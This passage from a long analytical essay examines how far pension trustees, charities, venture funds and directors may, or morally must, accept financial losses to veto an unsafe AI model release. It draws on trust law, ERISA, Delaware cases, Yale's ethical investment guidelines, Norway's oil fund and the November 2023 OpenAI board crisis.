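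Two Supreme Court judges approved the test in 2020, but one of them, Lord Carnwath, described the second condition as the absence of a "significant risk of financial detriment". Counsel in the *Butler-Sloss* case suggested that this may differ from a risk of significant detriment. Suppose that a £10 billion pension scheme owns £10 million of shares in the AI company, and that a veto would certainly halve their value. The scheme would lose £5 million, or 0.05 per cent of its assets. That loss is hardly significant, so the Law Commission's wording would permit the veto if the members shared the concern. But some loss is certain, so Lord Carnwath's wording, read literally, would forbid it.

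The Law Commission's wording makes more sense, because almost any decision carries a high risk of some trivial loss. But it would help a concentrated fund very little. If the AI company made up 40 per cent of the fund, the same fall in its shares would cost members a fifth of the fund's value.

### When a charity's purpose is at stake

Charity trustees have more freedom, because a charity's money exists to serve a purpose and an investment can work against that purpose. Nicholls gave the example of a cancer charity that owns tobacco shares. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2022), lawyers used to think that charity trustees could accept less than the maximum return only in "comparatively rare" cases.

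Two charities founded by members of the Sainsbury family tested this in 2022. The Ashden Trust had about £42 million and the Mark Leonard Trust about £22 million, and both worked mainly to protect the environment and help people in need. Their trustees wanted to hold only investments consistent with the Paris climate agreement. *Ethical investment by charity trustees*, a case note on the decision, explains that the trustees asked the court to approve the policy partly because the scope of *Harries* was unclear.

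The charities' investment manager estimated that the policy ruled out about 20 per cent of the investments otherwise available, and the trustees expected that figure to rise as companies published more about their emissions. Counsel for the Charity Commission, the regulator, said the policy excluded more than half of all publicly traded companies. The trustees expected to lose money in the short term and admitted they could not say how much. They set a target return of 4 per cent a year above inflation after fees, averaged over five years, which their investment manager thought they could reach.

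The Charity Commission and the Attorney General both argued that the trustees had not properly weighed the likely loss. Mr Justice Green disagreed and approved the policy. He also rejected the idea that "significant financial detriment" is a threshold that trustees must consider before anything else. He held that when an investment may conflict with a charity's purpose, trustees should weigh the likelihood and seriousness of the conflict against the likelihood and seriousness of the financial loss. If they do this properly and arrive at a reasonable policy, they have met their legal duty, even if a judge would have decided otherwise.

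A charity that exists to protect hospital patients could therefore accept a substantial loss to keep a model that endangers them off the market. A charity that restores cathedrals would find the same loss harder to justify, even though the danger to patients is equally serious. Protecting patients is not one of its purposes, and Green also warned trustees to be careful about investment decisions made on "purely moral grounds".

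The Charity Commission's counsel also complained that the trustees had not considered keeping their shares and pressing companies to change. Green thought they could reasonably conclude that the climate needed a more dramatic shift of investment. The complaint would be stronger against an investor with a blocking right, because selling the stake may give the veto to a buyer who will never use it.

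### American pensions and the trustee's motive

American law gives pension trustees less room to sacrifice returns. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which governs most private employers' pension plans, requires the people who run a plan to act solely in the interest of its members, for the exclusive purpose of providing benefits and paying reasonable expenses. In *Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer* (2014), the Supreme Court held that "benefits" here means financial benefits.

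*Spence v. American Airlines* applied this duty to shareholder votes. Bryan Spence, a pilot, sued the airline on behalf of members of its retirement plans. BlackRock managed much of the plans' money, and Spence objected that it used its shareholder votes to pursue environmental and social goals. In 2021, for example, BlackRock voted for some of the candidates an activist fund nominated to ExxonMobil's board in a campaign about climate change.

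In January 2025 Judge Reed O'Connor, of the federal trial court in northern Texas, found that the airline had run the plans with as much care as other employers did. But he held that it had been disloyal to the members, because it let its own corporate goals and its ties to BlackRock, a large shareholder in the airline, affect how it supervised their money. In September 2025 he awarded no damages because the members had not proved a loss, but he ordered the airline not to allow votes for non-financial ends and to add two independent members to the committee in charge of the plans.

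So the airline broke the law even though there was no proof that its conduct had cost the members money. Megarry would have found it hard to criticise a trustee who followed her conscience at no cost to the beneficiaries. But under O'Connor's reading, an American plan manager who vetoes a release purely to protect strangers may be disloyal even if the veto costs the members nothing. O'Connor is a single trial judge, the employer in his case had business reasons of its own to please BlackRock, and other courts may not go as far. An American plan manager who wants to veto a release would still be wise to record how the release threatens the members' savings.

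American politicians have been moving in the same direction as O'Connor. A 2022 Department of Labor rule let plan managers use social benefits to choose between investments that served the members' financial interests equally well. In May 2025 the department told a federal appeals court that it would replace the rule. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would write tighter limits on non-financial considerations into ERISA itself.

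In Britain, ministers said in 2025 that they would legislate for official guidance on pension trustees' investment duties. Their Pension Schemes Bill, as introduced that June, included a power to make some workplace schemes invest in particular types of asset. A scheme could claim an exemption if investing in them would cause its members material financial harm. So although the government wanted to direct pension money towards a public goal, it accepted a limit on how much savers should lose as a result.

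Many of the funds that hold vetoes over AI companies are not pension funds, though pension funds may have invested in them. ERISA generally does not apply to a venture fund's own decisions if pension plans hold less than a quarter of each class of its shares, or if it qualifies as a venture capital operating company, which takes an active part in the businesses it owns. The fund manager's duties come mainly from her agreement with the investors. If the fund is a Delaware limited partnership, as many are, that agreement can reduce or remove her fiduciary duties, though not her duty to deal in good faith. It could, for instance, let her veto an unsafe release even if doing so costs the fund up to a tenth of its value. If she never asked for such a term, she is partly responsible for the limits she cites when she says the money is not hers to lose.

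### Directors who want to put safety first

A director must act for the company and all its stockholders, unlike the shareholder who appointed her. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this duty as a limit on how boards can use their power.

In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge held that directors of a for-profit company can't defend a strategy that openly rejects increasing its value for stockholders. The case concerned the classified advertising website craigslist, which Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled and ran largely as a community service. The auction company eBay owned more than a quarter of the shares. The judge struck down a plan that would dilute the stake of any shareholder who bought more shares, which the two men had adopted to stop eBay from ever taking over and changing the site's culture.

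The founders lost partly because they were so frank. Delaware judges rarely second-guess directors who are well informed and have no personal stake in a decision, and a director who opposes an unsafe release can usually cite the risk of lawsuits, regulatory action or lost customers. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* similarly argues that when a company replaces staff with AI, its board risks the company's reputation and goodwill if it ignores the people affected. This reasoning works as long as safety also serves long-term value. If the director believes the release would be very profitable and would harm only strangers, she can't lawfully vote against it for their sake alone, unless the release would itself be illegal.

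### When a veto makes the investor liable

A shareholder can lose its freedom to vote selfishly, as Georgetown did when it used its power over Basho's fundraising to take over the company. According to Laster (2018), in *Basho Technologies Holdco B, LLC v. Georgetown Basho Investors, LLC*, one venture firm offered $10 million, valuing Basho at $71 million before the new money. Georgetown refused because the deal would have weakened its blocking rights, and lent Basho money instead. It allowed a customer's $3.75 million investment only after Basho had agreed to the loan. Eventually, Georgetown could demand full control of the company in return for only $2.5 million in new money.

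Because Georgetown had controlled that decision, it had to prove that the terms were entirely fair to Basho, and it could not. The judge ordered Georgetown and Chester Davenport, who ran it, to pay $17,490,650 for the damage that financing caused. Georgetown, Davenport and a Georgetown employee on Basho's board also had to pay $2,778,228 for later enriching themselves at Basho's expense. Together, the awards make up the $20.3 million that Mundiya and colleagues reported. By the time of the trial, Basho had gone into liquidation and its shares were worthless.

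To reassure other venture investors, Laster cited earlier decisions in which a shareholder who used a contractual right for its own ends, even if this forced the company into a decision, was only using its own property. It would be strange if the law protected a selfish veto but punished an investor for one meant to protect hospital patients.

The danger comes from combining a veto with other kinds of pressure. Laster's examples of influence that can add up to control include lending the company money, being a key supplier or customer, appointing directors and having close ties to managers. An investor that also rents computers to an AI company may have most of these. If it blocks a release for safety reasons, it should therefore explain its objection openly and ask for nothing in return.

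Delaware has since made liability of this kind less likely. In March 2025 its legislature amended the state's corporate law so that an investor with neither a majority of the votes nor the right to elect most of the board counts as a controlling stockholder only if it has at least a third of the votes and the power to manage the business. A fund with 15 per cent and a veto is now well outside that definition, though it can still be liable for other wrongs, such as breaking its contract.

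### Public benefit corporations

Founders who want directors to be able to put safety ahead of profit can choose another legal form, the *public benefit corporation*. This is a for-profit company whose charter also names one or more public benefits. Anthropic is one, and OpenAI's business has been one since October 2025. Under Delaware law, the directors of such a company must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and the benefit named in the charter.

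The directors of a public benefit corporation could therefore hold back a model because it endangers hospital patients, even if they expected the delay to reduce the shares' value. The statute does not specify how much weight to give the patients' interests. The directors' decision stands if they are informed and have no conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. This standard would probably allow one board to give up $1 billion to prevent a serious danger and another to release the same model.

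The patients can't sue over either decision, even though they have the most to lose from a careless balance. Only stockholders can enforce the balancing duty, and they must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

The form also does not oblige an investor to use its own veto, since the duty to balance falls on the directors. But it does weaken the excuse that an investor must protect its fellow shareholders' profits, because those shareholders bought into a company whose charter includes aims besides profit.

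### Why legal permission does not settle the moral question

A pension trustee may not legally give up a significant part of her members' savings to protect strangers. An investor using its own money may make that sacrifice, as may a venture manager whose agreement allows it and a charity if the danger conflicts with its purpose. Hardly anyone has a legal duty to make it. Trustees must obey the law and consider risks to their own fund, and directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh the public's interests, but none of these rules requires an investor to veto a lawful release at a loss to protect strangers.

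An investor that is legally free to veto may still have a moral duty to do so, just as the man at the pond must wade in even where no law requires it. The legal limits are also a poor guide to how much either must give up, because judges developed them to protect savers and charities from the people who manage their money. Whether a loss counts as "significant" for a pension scheme depends on the size of the scheme, not on how many patients the veto would save. A moral limit that ignored that number would be very hard to defend.

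A legal prohibition carries more moral weight than a permission. The savers handed over their money on certain terms, and a trustee who breaks those terms wrongs them, however good her reasons. She may also have to repay the loss herself. If her veto cost the scheme $40 million and a court found her in breach, she could face a claim that would ruin her. That is far more than the moderate sacrifice Barry and Øverland would ask of a bystander.

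But a trustee in this position can usually do something other than sign. She can ask the members whether they share her concern, commission a proper estimate of the loss, or seek court approval as the Sainsbury trustees did. If she has tried these and the law still forbids the veto, "it's not our money" is a good defence in all but the gravest cases. The defence is much weaker for a venture manager who was free to agree different terms with her clients. Yale and Norway's oil fund have shown that an owner can write its rules on harmful companies before it has to decide about a particular one.

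## Yale and Norway's oil fund: written rules on when an owner must act at a cost

In the late 1960s, American students began asking their universities to use their shares against companies they thought were doing harm. The students objected to business in apartheid South Africa, strip mining, anti-personnel weapons and discrimination in hiring, and on some campuses the protests threatened to halt teaching. John Simon, a law professor at Yale, and two scholars of ethics and religion, Charles Powers and Jon Gunnemann, led a seminar at Yale on how universities should respond. Their book, *The Ethical Investor* (1972), ends with a set of guidelines. Yale's governing board adopted them the same year, and Yale says they became a blueprint for other universities.

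The book starts from the view that a university should normally invest for the highest return, as the law professor Mundheim explains in *The University as a Shareholder and Investor in Publicly Held Corporations*. But it holds that no company may profit by causing "social injury", which means harm to consumers, employees or other people, particularly by breaking laws that protect their health, safety or basic freedoms. A shareholder that learns of such an injury must do whatever it can to prevent or correct the harm. The book calls this duty the "moral minimum". The shareholder has no duty to make the company do good in other ways.

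Under this definition, a company does not cause social injury merely by doing business with another company that does. This exclusion matters for AI because, on its face, it means that an owner of a laboratory must act when the laboratory releases a dangerous model, but an owner of the cloud company that rents computers to the laboratory need not.

### The Kew Gardens principle

*The Ethical Investor* uses the murder of Kitty Genovese to explain why a shareholder may have a duty to act when a company's managers are the ones doing harm. Genovese was stabbed to death in the Kew Gardens district of New York in 1964. Newspapers reported that dozens of neighbours saw or heard the attack and did nothing, though later research suggests that far fewer understood what was happening. The book draws its *Kew Gardens principle* from the public's anger at the neighbours. Under this principle, a person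 who did not cause a danger can still have a duty to act, depending on need, proximity, capability and last resort.

Someone must be in serious *need*. *Proximity* depends largely on knowing about the danger, so a neighbour who hears the screams counts as close to it, while one who sleeps through them does not. *Capability* means that there is something we can reasonably expect the person to do, such as phoning the police, which anyone could have done without stepping in front of the knife. *Last resort* means that the duty grows stronger as it becomes less likely that anyone else will help.

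A fund with the only veto over an unsafe model easily meets these conditions. The patients' need is serious, the testers have told the fund about the danger, it can withhold its signature, and nobody else can stop the release. The principle gives much less guidance on how much the fund must give up. It was based on a case in which a phone call would have been enough, and the only sacrifice it clearly does not require is risking one's life. A loss of $50 million falls somewhere between the two.

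Peat (1973), in *The University Portfolio and Social Responsibility*, called relying on this analogy one of the book's major weaknesses. He wanted the book to examine what it means to be an investor, because swapping "pieces of paper" on the New York Stock Exchange is surely not the same as putting venture capital into a company. This objection is fair for a university that bought a few General Motors shares from another investor. It does little to help a venture fund, whose money went to the company, making the fund a contributor.

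Peat also unfairly reduced the principle to a duty to do whatever one can "no matter how futile the effort may appear". Under the guidelines, a university should stop using its shareholder rights and sell its shares once success within a reasonable time looks unlikely.

### What the Yale guidelines count as too much

The guidelines limit a university's financial loss in an odd way, by having it sell the investment. Mundheim quotes the authors' explanation that the cost to a university would be minimal, partly because the guidelines require that "securities be sold if the correction of social injury significantly impairs the return". The university therefore never has to keep an investment once it expects that correcting the injury will significantly reduce its return. The quoted passage does not define how large a reduction counts as significant.

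Selling may do little damage when a university owns a small fraction of a listed company, because the buyer can vote the shares. If an investor with a blocking right expected its veto to halve the value of its stake, though, it could sell instead of using the veto, and the release would go ahead unless the buyer objected. The rule protects the owner's money well, but it removes such an investor's duty in exactly the cases where blocking is expensive.

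Another clause, quoted in Yale's *Ethical Investing Policy*, covers cases in which correcting a harm would put the company at a "serious competitive disadvantage" against others in its industry that do the same harm. The university does not force the company to act alone until it has determined that nobody can persuade management to bring about an industry-wide correction. The book's example is a company that pollutes waterways within the law and could stop only by spending enormous sums. The book recommends that the company's shareholders press it to lead a clean-up across the industry.

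As originally written, the clause only delays action. If the attempt at an industry-wide solution fails, the university may press the company to act alone. In 2013 a committee of Yale's governing board said that Yale should not support shareholder resolutions that would impose a serious competitive disadvantage of this kind, and did not mention seeking an industry-wide solution first. At least for votes on resolutions, the disadvantage seems to have become a reason to withhold support altogether rather than to wait.

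The difference matters a great deal when an AI company has a rival close behind. Its chief executive can nearly always claim a competitive disadvantage, and under the 2013 wording that claim could defeat any objection from an investor. Under the original wording, the investor must ask whether the rival would hold back too. Even that test is poorly suited to a model release. An investor can still act on a polluted river after two years of negotiation, but a chief executive wants an answer about a release within the month. An investor that waits to hear from the rest of the industry has in practice consented, unless its contract lets it withhold consent while it waits.

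Another clause covers harms that only government can properly correct. In those cases, the university does no more than urge the company's managers to ask the authorities to act. An investor may be right that AI safety across the whole industry is a problem of this kind, but a company can hold back a particular model without help from a legislature.

The last exception protects the university. In "extraordinary circumstances" it need not act if acting would probably damage its ability to educate, for example by provoking a government or deeply dividing the university. The guidelines treat these strategic costs more seriously than lost income, for which the only way out is to sell. A university can survive a poor year on the stock market more easily than a hostile government, and its purpose is to teach. A venture fund wanting the same exception would have to name a purpose of comparable importance,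 and earning a return probably wouldn't qualify.

Most of these rules assume listed shares and public votes. In 2002 Yale began working out how to apply them to its private investments, where a small group of investors usually holds control and there are no shareholder resolutions. If one of Yale's private fund managers engages in socially injurious activity, Yale may raise the matter with the manager, end the relationship or, as a last resort, sell its interest in the fund. A venture manager with a veto over an AI company could therefore have clients who would object more to her approving a risky decision than to a lower return.

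The book also has a general test of costs against benefits, and anyone who thinks the costs are too high has to prove it. Mundheim pointed out that whoever has to prove this will usually lose, because the benefits to society are hard to measure and hard to compare with the costs to a university. He added that the book had left out a cost. If universities succeeded in making much of American industry pay for the harm it does, returns would probably fall across the whole market, at least for a while, and a university could not avoid the loss by selling one company's shares and buying another's.

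An investor with a veto knows more about its own losses than outsiders do, which is a good reason to make it prove them. Making the investor prove how likely the harm is would be less fair, because the company has the test results.

### POSCO and the small shareholder

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global invests the state's oil and gas income abroad. Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), part of the central bank, runs the fund, which owns small stakes in thousands of companies. Under ethical guidelines dating from 2004, the fund may exclude companies because of what they make, such as tobacco, or because of how they behave. A separate Council on Ethics investigates companies and recommends exclusions.

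One of its holdings was POSCO, a South Korean steelmaker that planned mines, a steelworks and related infrastructure in the Indian state of Odisha. According to NBIM's *Complaint regarding POSCO*, the project was one of the largest foreign investments planned in India. In October 2012 four campaign groups complained, mainly that POSCO had been passive about alleged human rights violations connected with the project. They also complained about two of POSCO's minority shareholders, NBIM and the Dutch pension fund ABP.

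They relied on the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, standards of conduct that governments recommend to companies. Each participating country has a national contact point (NCP), which hears complaints and tries to mediate but can't impose fines. The Norwegian NCP's *Initial Assessment* (2012) held that NBIM is an enterprise under the Guidelines and that the complaint deserved further examination. ABP's side reached an agreement with the complainants, but NBIM refused to take part.

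The Norwegian NCP's *Final Statement* (2013) followed in May. OECD Watch, which tracks these complaints, reports that the NCP confirmed that the Guidelines apply to minority shareholders. It also found that NBIM had breached them by refusing to cooperate and by having no strategy for dealing with human rights risks at the companies it invested in. The NCP advised NBIM to publish such a strategy, which would make it harder for critics to claim that NBIM dealt with these risks at random.

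The contact point faulted NBIM for how it handled its role as a shareholder. It did not hold that NBIM had to stop the steelworks, which a small shareholder could hardly have done. In June 2013 the South Korean contact point rejected the complaint against POSCO itself because it considered the dispute a matter for the Indian authorities. So an investor can fail in its own duties even when nobody has ruled on the company's conduct. An AI investor that never asks to see test results would be open to the same criticism, and could not excuse its signature by pleading ignorance.

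It remained unclear how much a small owner must do. Campaigners later complained about NBIM's shares in POSCO and Daewoo International, which they accused of using child and forced labour through a subsidiary in Uzbekistan's cotton industry. The Norwegian NCP noted that the complaint raised the question of what checks one can expect from a minority shareholder.

### Leverage, severity and a crucial relationship

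The United Nations had given a fuller answer in 2011, when its Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. John Ruggie, a political scientist and the UN's special representative on the subject, wrote them. Under Principle 19 and its commentary, what a company should do about harm to people's rights depends on its connection to the harm. A company that causes or contributes to the harm must stop. Even a company that has not contributed may be directly linked to the harm by a business relationship, as NBIM perhaps was to events in Odisha through its shares.

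Wood (2012), in *The Case for Leverage-Based Corporate Human Rights Responsibility*, sets out the steps for a company that is only linked to the harm. If the company has *leverage*, meaning the ability to influence whoever is doing the harm, it should use that leverage. If it has none, it should look for ways to gain some, such as by acting with others. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, weighing how severe the abuse is, how important the relationship is to the company, and whether leaving would itself hurt people.

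The commentary treats a relationship as crucial if it provides something essential to the company's business that has no reasonable alternative. An investor that builds its own products on an AI company's models might well have such a relationship. Even then, the more severe the abuse, the sooner the company must see improvement or decide whether to leave. A company that stays should be able to show that it is still trying to reduce the harm, and must be prepared to accept the reputational, financial and legal consequences.

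The importance of the relationship matters only at the last step, when a company without leverage is deciding whether to leave, so this is not a general permission to tolerate harm when a partnership is valuable enough. An investor with a blocking right has plenty of leverage. Under the Principles, it should use that leverage, and they list no loss that would excuse it from doing so. If its signature allows the release, the investor may also count as contributing to the harm, and then the leniency towards companies that are merely linked to harm does not apply.

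Ruggie objected that basing a duty on power alone would turn "can" into "ought" and invite manipulation. A government, for example, could leave its own work to a rich company operating in its territory. An AI company could exploit an investor's veto in a similar way, by making reckless decisions and leaving the investor to pay for stopping them. The investor should refuse to go along with this, but the patients would be in the same danger whatever the company's motives.

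Wood defends a broader duty than Ruggie's. He thinks a company must use its leverage, even where it has contributed nothing to the harm, if the threat to human rights is substantial and the company has a morally significant connection to the victim or the wrongdoer and can make a difference at an "acceptable cost". This resembles the Kew Gardens principle, with the connection partly replacing the last-resort condition. It also makes the cost limit explicit, though Wood elsewhere speaks of "modest" cost, which is much less than an investor might find acceptable in a grave case.

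He argues that a company can have a duty to make an effort even where it does not control the outcome, so the mere possibility that the AI company will find a way around a veto does not excuse the investor from trying. He also agrees with the philosopher Tom Sorell that a company which loses its wealth keeps its human rights obligations, although it may become less able to meet them. A fund that has had a bad year therefore still has obligations regarding the patients' safety.

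### What exclusions have cost

The words "significant", "crucial" and "acceptable" don't specify the size of the loss. Funds that refuse to own certain companies have tried to measure how much they lose by doing so.

NBIM compares the return on its benchmark, the list of shares the Norwegian government uses to judge its performance, with what the same list would have returned without ethical exclusions. In its reports from the late 2010s, it estimated that exclusions since 2006 had lowered the return by a few hundredths of a percentage point a year. The loss came from excluding companies for their products, mainly tobacco and weapons, and was partly offset by excluding companies for their conduct, because many of those companies later did worse than the market. On shares worth $1 trillion, a loss of 0.05 percentage points a year would be $500 million.

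CalPERS, the pension fund for public employees in California, decided in 2000 to give up tobacco shares. Its consultant, Wilshire Associates, later estimated that the decision had cost the fund roughly $3 billion by the end of 2014. That was about 1 per cent of the fund, which was then worth about $300 billion. In 2016 the board considered buying tobacco shares again, but it kept the ban and extended it.

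The two estimates cover different periods and exclusions, and both depend heavily on how tobacco stocks happened to perform. Still, they show that large, diversified owners, including some that manage other people's pensions, have knowingly accepted losses of about this size for an ethical policy. The estimates don't measure how much an owner would be willing to lose if one company made up a large part of its wealth.

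### Norway suspends its rules

Norway faced that problem in 2025. Its fund had become a very large owner of American technology companies by following the market. In August, after months of public argument about the war in Gaza, NBIM excluded five Israeli banks and the American bulldozer maker Caterpillar. The United States government said it was very troubled by the Caterpillar decision.

In November parliament suspended the rules for ethical exclusions. Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister, argued that the rules might otherwise force the fund to sell its shares in some of the world's largest companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, because they sold services to the Israeli state. The fund would then no longer be invested broadly in global stock markets, and Norway relies on it to pay for much of its public spending. Exclusions already in force stayed in place, and the government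 ordered a review of the rules, which it expected to take about a year.

Left-wing parties and campaigners objected that parliament was dropping its principles just when they had become expensive. The objection has some merit. The rules were based on what a company made or did and how serious the harm was, and the fund had applied them to tobacco makers and a Korean steelmaker. If the same conduct is acceptable in a company because it is worth trillions of dollars, then whether the harm counts has started to depend on the size of the owner's stake.

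The government still had a reasonable case. Selling the largest technology companies would leave every Norwegian worse off if those companies kept outgrowing the rest of the market, and the people who wrote the rules in 2004 had not imagined companies of that size. Parliament represents the fund's owners, so no manager was overriding her clients. It also acted in public and before any forced sale, which is more honest than keeping the rules and quietly finding that no technology company ever broke them.

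Parliament can't claim that the old rules always contained a cost limit. It added one once the fund faced a large loss, which is a bad time to set a limit because whoever sets it already knows whom it will excuse. American displeasure made matters worse. A government's hostility is the kind of strategic cost that Yale's guidelines expressly mention, and a fund that expects to give way to it would do better to write that down beforehand.

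An AI investor should likewise agree on a cost limit with its clients when it negotiates the veto, while clients who dislike the limit can still invest elsewhere. If it promises only to "take safety seriously", it will have to choose a limit while the chief executive waits for an answer.

### Selling and blocking

Yale's rules treat selling as a last resort, and Norway's fund excludes companies by selling their shares. But a sale may not protect anybody, because somebody else buys the shares and the company carries on as before. *The Ethical Investor* compares divestment to a soldier in a war film who runs out of ammunition and throws his rifle at the enemy. A 1972 letter in The Harvard Crimson, also titled "The Ethical Investor" and apparently by one of the book's co-authors, argues that a sale frees the company from pressure that a concerned shareholder could have kept up.

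If enough investors refused to own a company, it might have to pay more to raise money. Peat doubted that universities' buying power alone could have this effect on a major corporation, although he thought bad publicity might add to it. *University Trustees Should Say No to Divestment* (2026) goes further and argues that universities should commit to investing solely on financial grounds, partly because divestment is unlikely to produce the social benefits its supporters want.

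A successful veto keeps the dangerous model off the market, at least for a time. A fund that sells its shares, by contrast, gets the market price for them and loses only if they do better than whatever it buys instead. The small losses in Norway and California are therefore not evidence that blocking a model is cheap.

These rules may be evidence of how much an owner can fairly be expected to lose. A fund that gives up 0.05 per cent a year for twenty years loses about 1 per cent of its value. A fund with 2 per cent of its money in an AI company would lose the same amount if its veto halved the value of those shares. If that loss is acceptable for a sale that may prevent no harm, it is hard to see why it would be too much for a veto that may keep criminals out of a hospital's computers.

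An owner could answer that it sold its tobacco shares to avoid living off the profits, not to prevent smoking, and that the sale fully achieved this aim whatever smokers went on to do. This is a respectable reason for selling, and it means that the amount spent on exclusions does not directly measure what an owner would pay to protect strangers. But an owner would have strange ethics if it would give up 1 per cent of its wealth to avoid profiting from harm and refuse to give up as much to keep patients from being hurt.

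## OpenAI in November 2023: a board decision reversed within days

A veto protects people only if the company can't get around it. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, and no court overturned the decision. But four days later the company announced his return, because nearly all the staff had threatened to leave and Microsoft had offered to employ them.

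The directors ran the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's profit-making business. They were not investors, and OpenAI (2023) noted at the time that the independent directors held no shares in the company. They also were not blocking a dangerous model, so the dismissal is poor evidence of how a company would respond to a safety veto. It is good evidence of how staff and a business partner can get around an undisputed legal power.

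### Five days in November

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added the business in 2019 to raise capital. Reuters' *OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO's abrupt firing* (2023) reports that Microsoft owned 49 per cent of the business and the nonprofit only 2 per cent, but the nonprofit's board still controlled it. Altman and Greg Brockman, the chairman, sat on that board with the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

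Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, the independent directors asked him for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Sutskever gave this testimony under oath in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. A jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 because he had sued too late, and did not rule on their merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

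On Friday 17 November the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, and he soon quit. Microsoft's chief executive said the same day that Microsoft remained committed to OpenAI and had a long-term agreement that gave Microsoft everything it needed (Nadella, 2023, *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*).

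By Saturday, angry investors were campaigning for Altman's return (Fortune, 2023). They had little power to force it. Most of the venture firms had bought in that April through a $300 million share purchase, which gave them a share of profits but no control (Mathews, 2023, *OpenAI’s venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table*).

On Sunday the board stood by its decision to remove Altman and appointed another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Just before midnight, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. Microsoft also committed to hiring anyone at OpenAI who wanted to join them.

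On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reported about 500 signatures at first. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put the count at 747 out of 770, or 97 per cent, by the end of the day. The Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee. Sutskever also signed, and apologised for his part in the dismissal.

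Investors were meanwhile taking legal advice about suing the board. Reuters reported that they feared losing hundreds of millions of dollars, but Paul Weitzel, a law professor, thought they would have a "weak case" because the law gives companies broad latitude, even for decisions that backfire. Employees also had money at stake, because investors had been planning to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Mathews reported that the deal would probably collapse without Altman.

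Shear threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Late on Tuesday, Altman and Nadella announced that Altman would return under a new board. D'Angelo was the only director to keep his seat. Bret Taylor joined as chair, and Larry Summers joined as a director. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. In a message OpenAI published, Altman told staff that the company had not lost a single employee or customer.

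### What the directors were objecting to

A committee set up by the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary, it concluded that the previous directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that they were entitled to dismiss him, though his conduct did not oblige them to, and that they had moved quickly, without warning key partners, and had not expected to destabilise the company.

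The committee published only a summary, so outsiders can't check how WilmerHale reached these findings. Later testimony broadly supports the findings. Toner described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

Safety played some part in the dispute. One section of Sutskever's memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's view of the company's deployment safety board, an internal body that reviews releases. Sutskever admitted that he had heard this only from Murati and had not checked it with the colleague. Directors can hardly oversee safety if they can't trust what the chief executive tells them about safety reviews. But dismissing Altman for that reason would still be very different from blocking a model that testers had called unsafe.

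### How the staff got around the board

The employees had no vote, but the business was worth little without them. Minor Myers, another law professor, told Reuters that they had more leverage over the board than the venture investors did. Microsoft's offer to hire them made their threat to leave believable, because Microsoft had enormous computing power and contractual rights to OpenAI's technology. Weiss argues that control over money, computers or knowledge can outweigh formal control of a start-up, and that even directors who care only about the public may give in if the company would otherwise fail.

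Nadella testified in 2026 that he made the offer to keep OpenAI from imploding and to protect Microsoft's investment (California Insider, *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*). The offer left the directors with very little to bargain with.

Nobody knows how many employees would have left. On Monday the directors were still ready to test the threat, according to The Irish Times, but they gave way before the staff had to carry it out.

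An investor that vetoes a model release is in a somewhat stronger position than OpenAI's board was. The model belongs to the company, so employees who leave can't lawfully take it with them. They would have to build another, which could take many months, unless their new employer already had a licence to use the original. Employees would probably also be less willing to resign over a delayed release than over the sudden dismissal of a popular chief executive.

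The risk of a revolt depends partly on how the investor behaves. Sutskever testified that the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced, and that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. An investor that objects early and explains the test results to employees is less likely to be surprised by their reaction. An investor that says nothing until the day of the release is partly to blame if the staff then rebel and its block fails.

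### Whether destroying the company could serve its mission

In their letter, the employees alleged that after the executives urged the directors to resign, the directors replied that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) carried an Associated Press report of the letter.

Sutskever later confirmed under oath that Toner had made a remark of this kind. The executives had told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. He recalled Toner answering, in even blunter terms, that it would be consistent. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but in November 2023 he thought the answer was "definitely" no.

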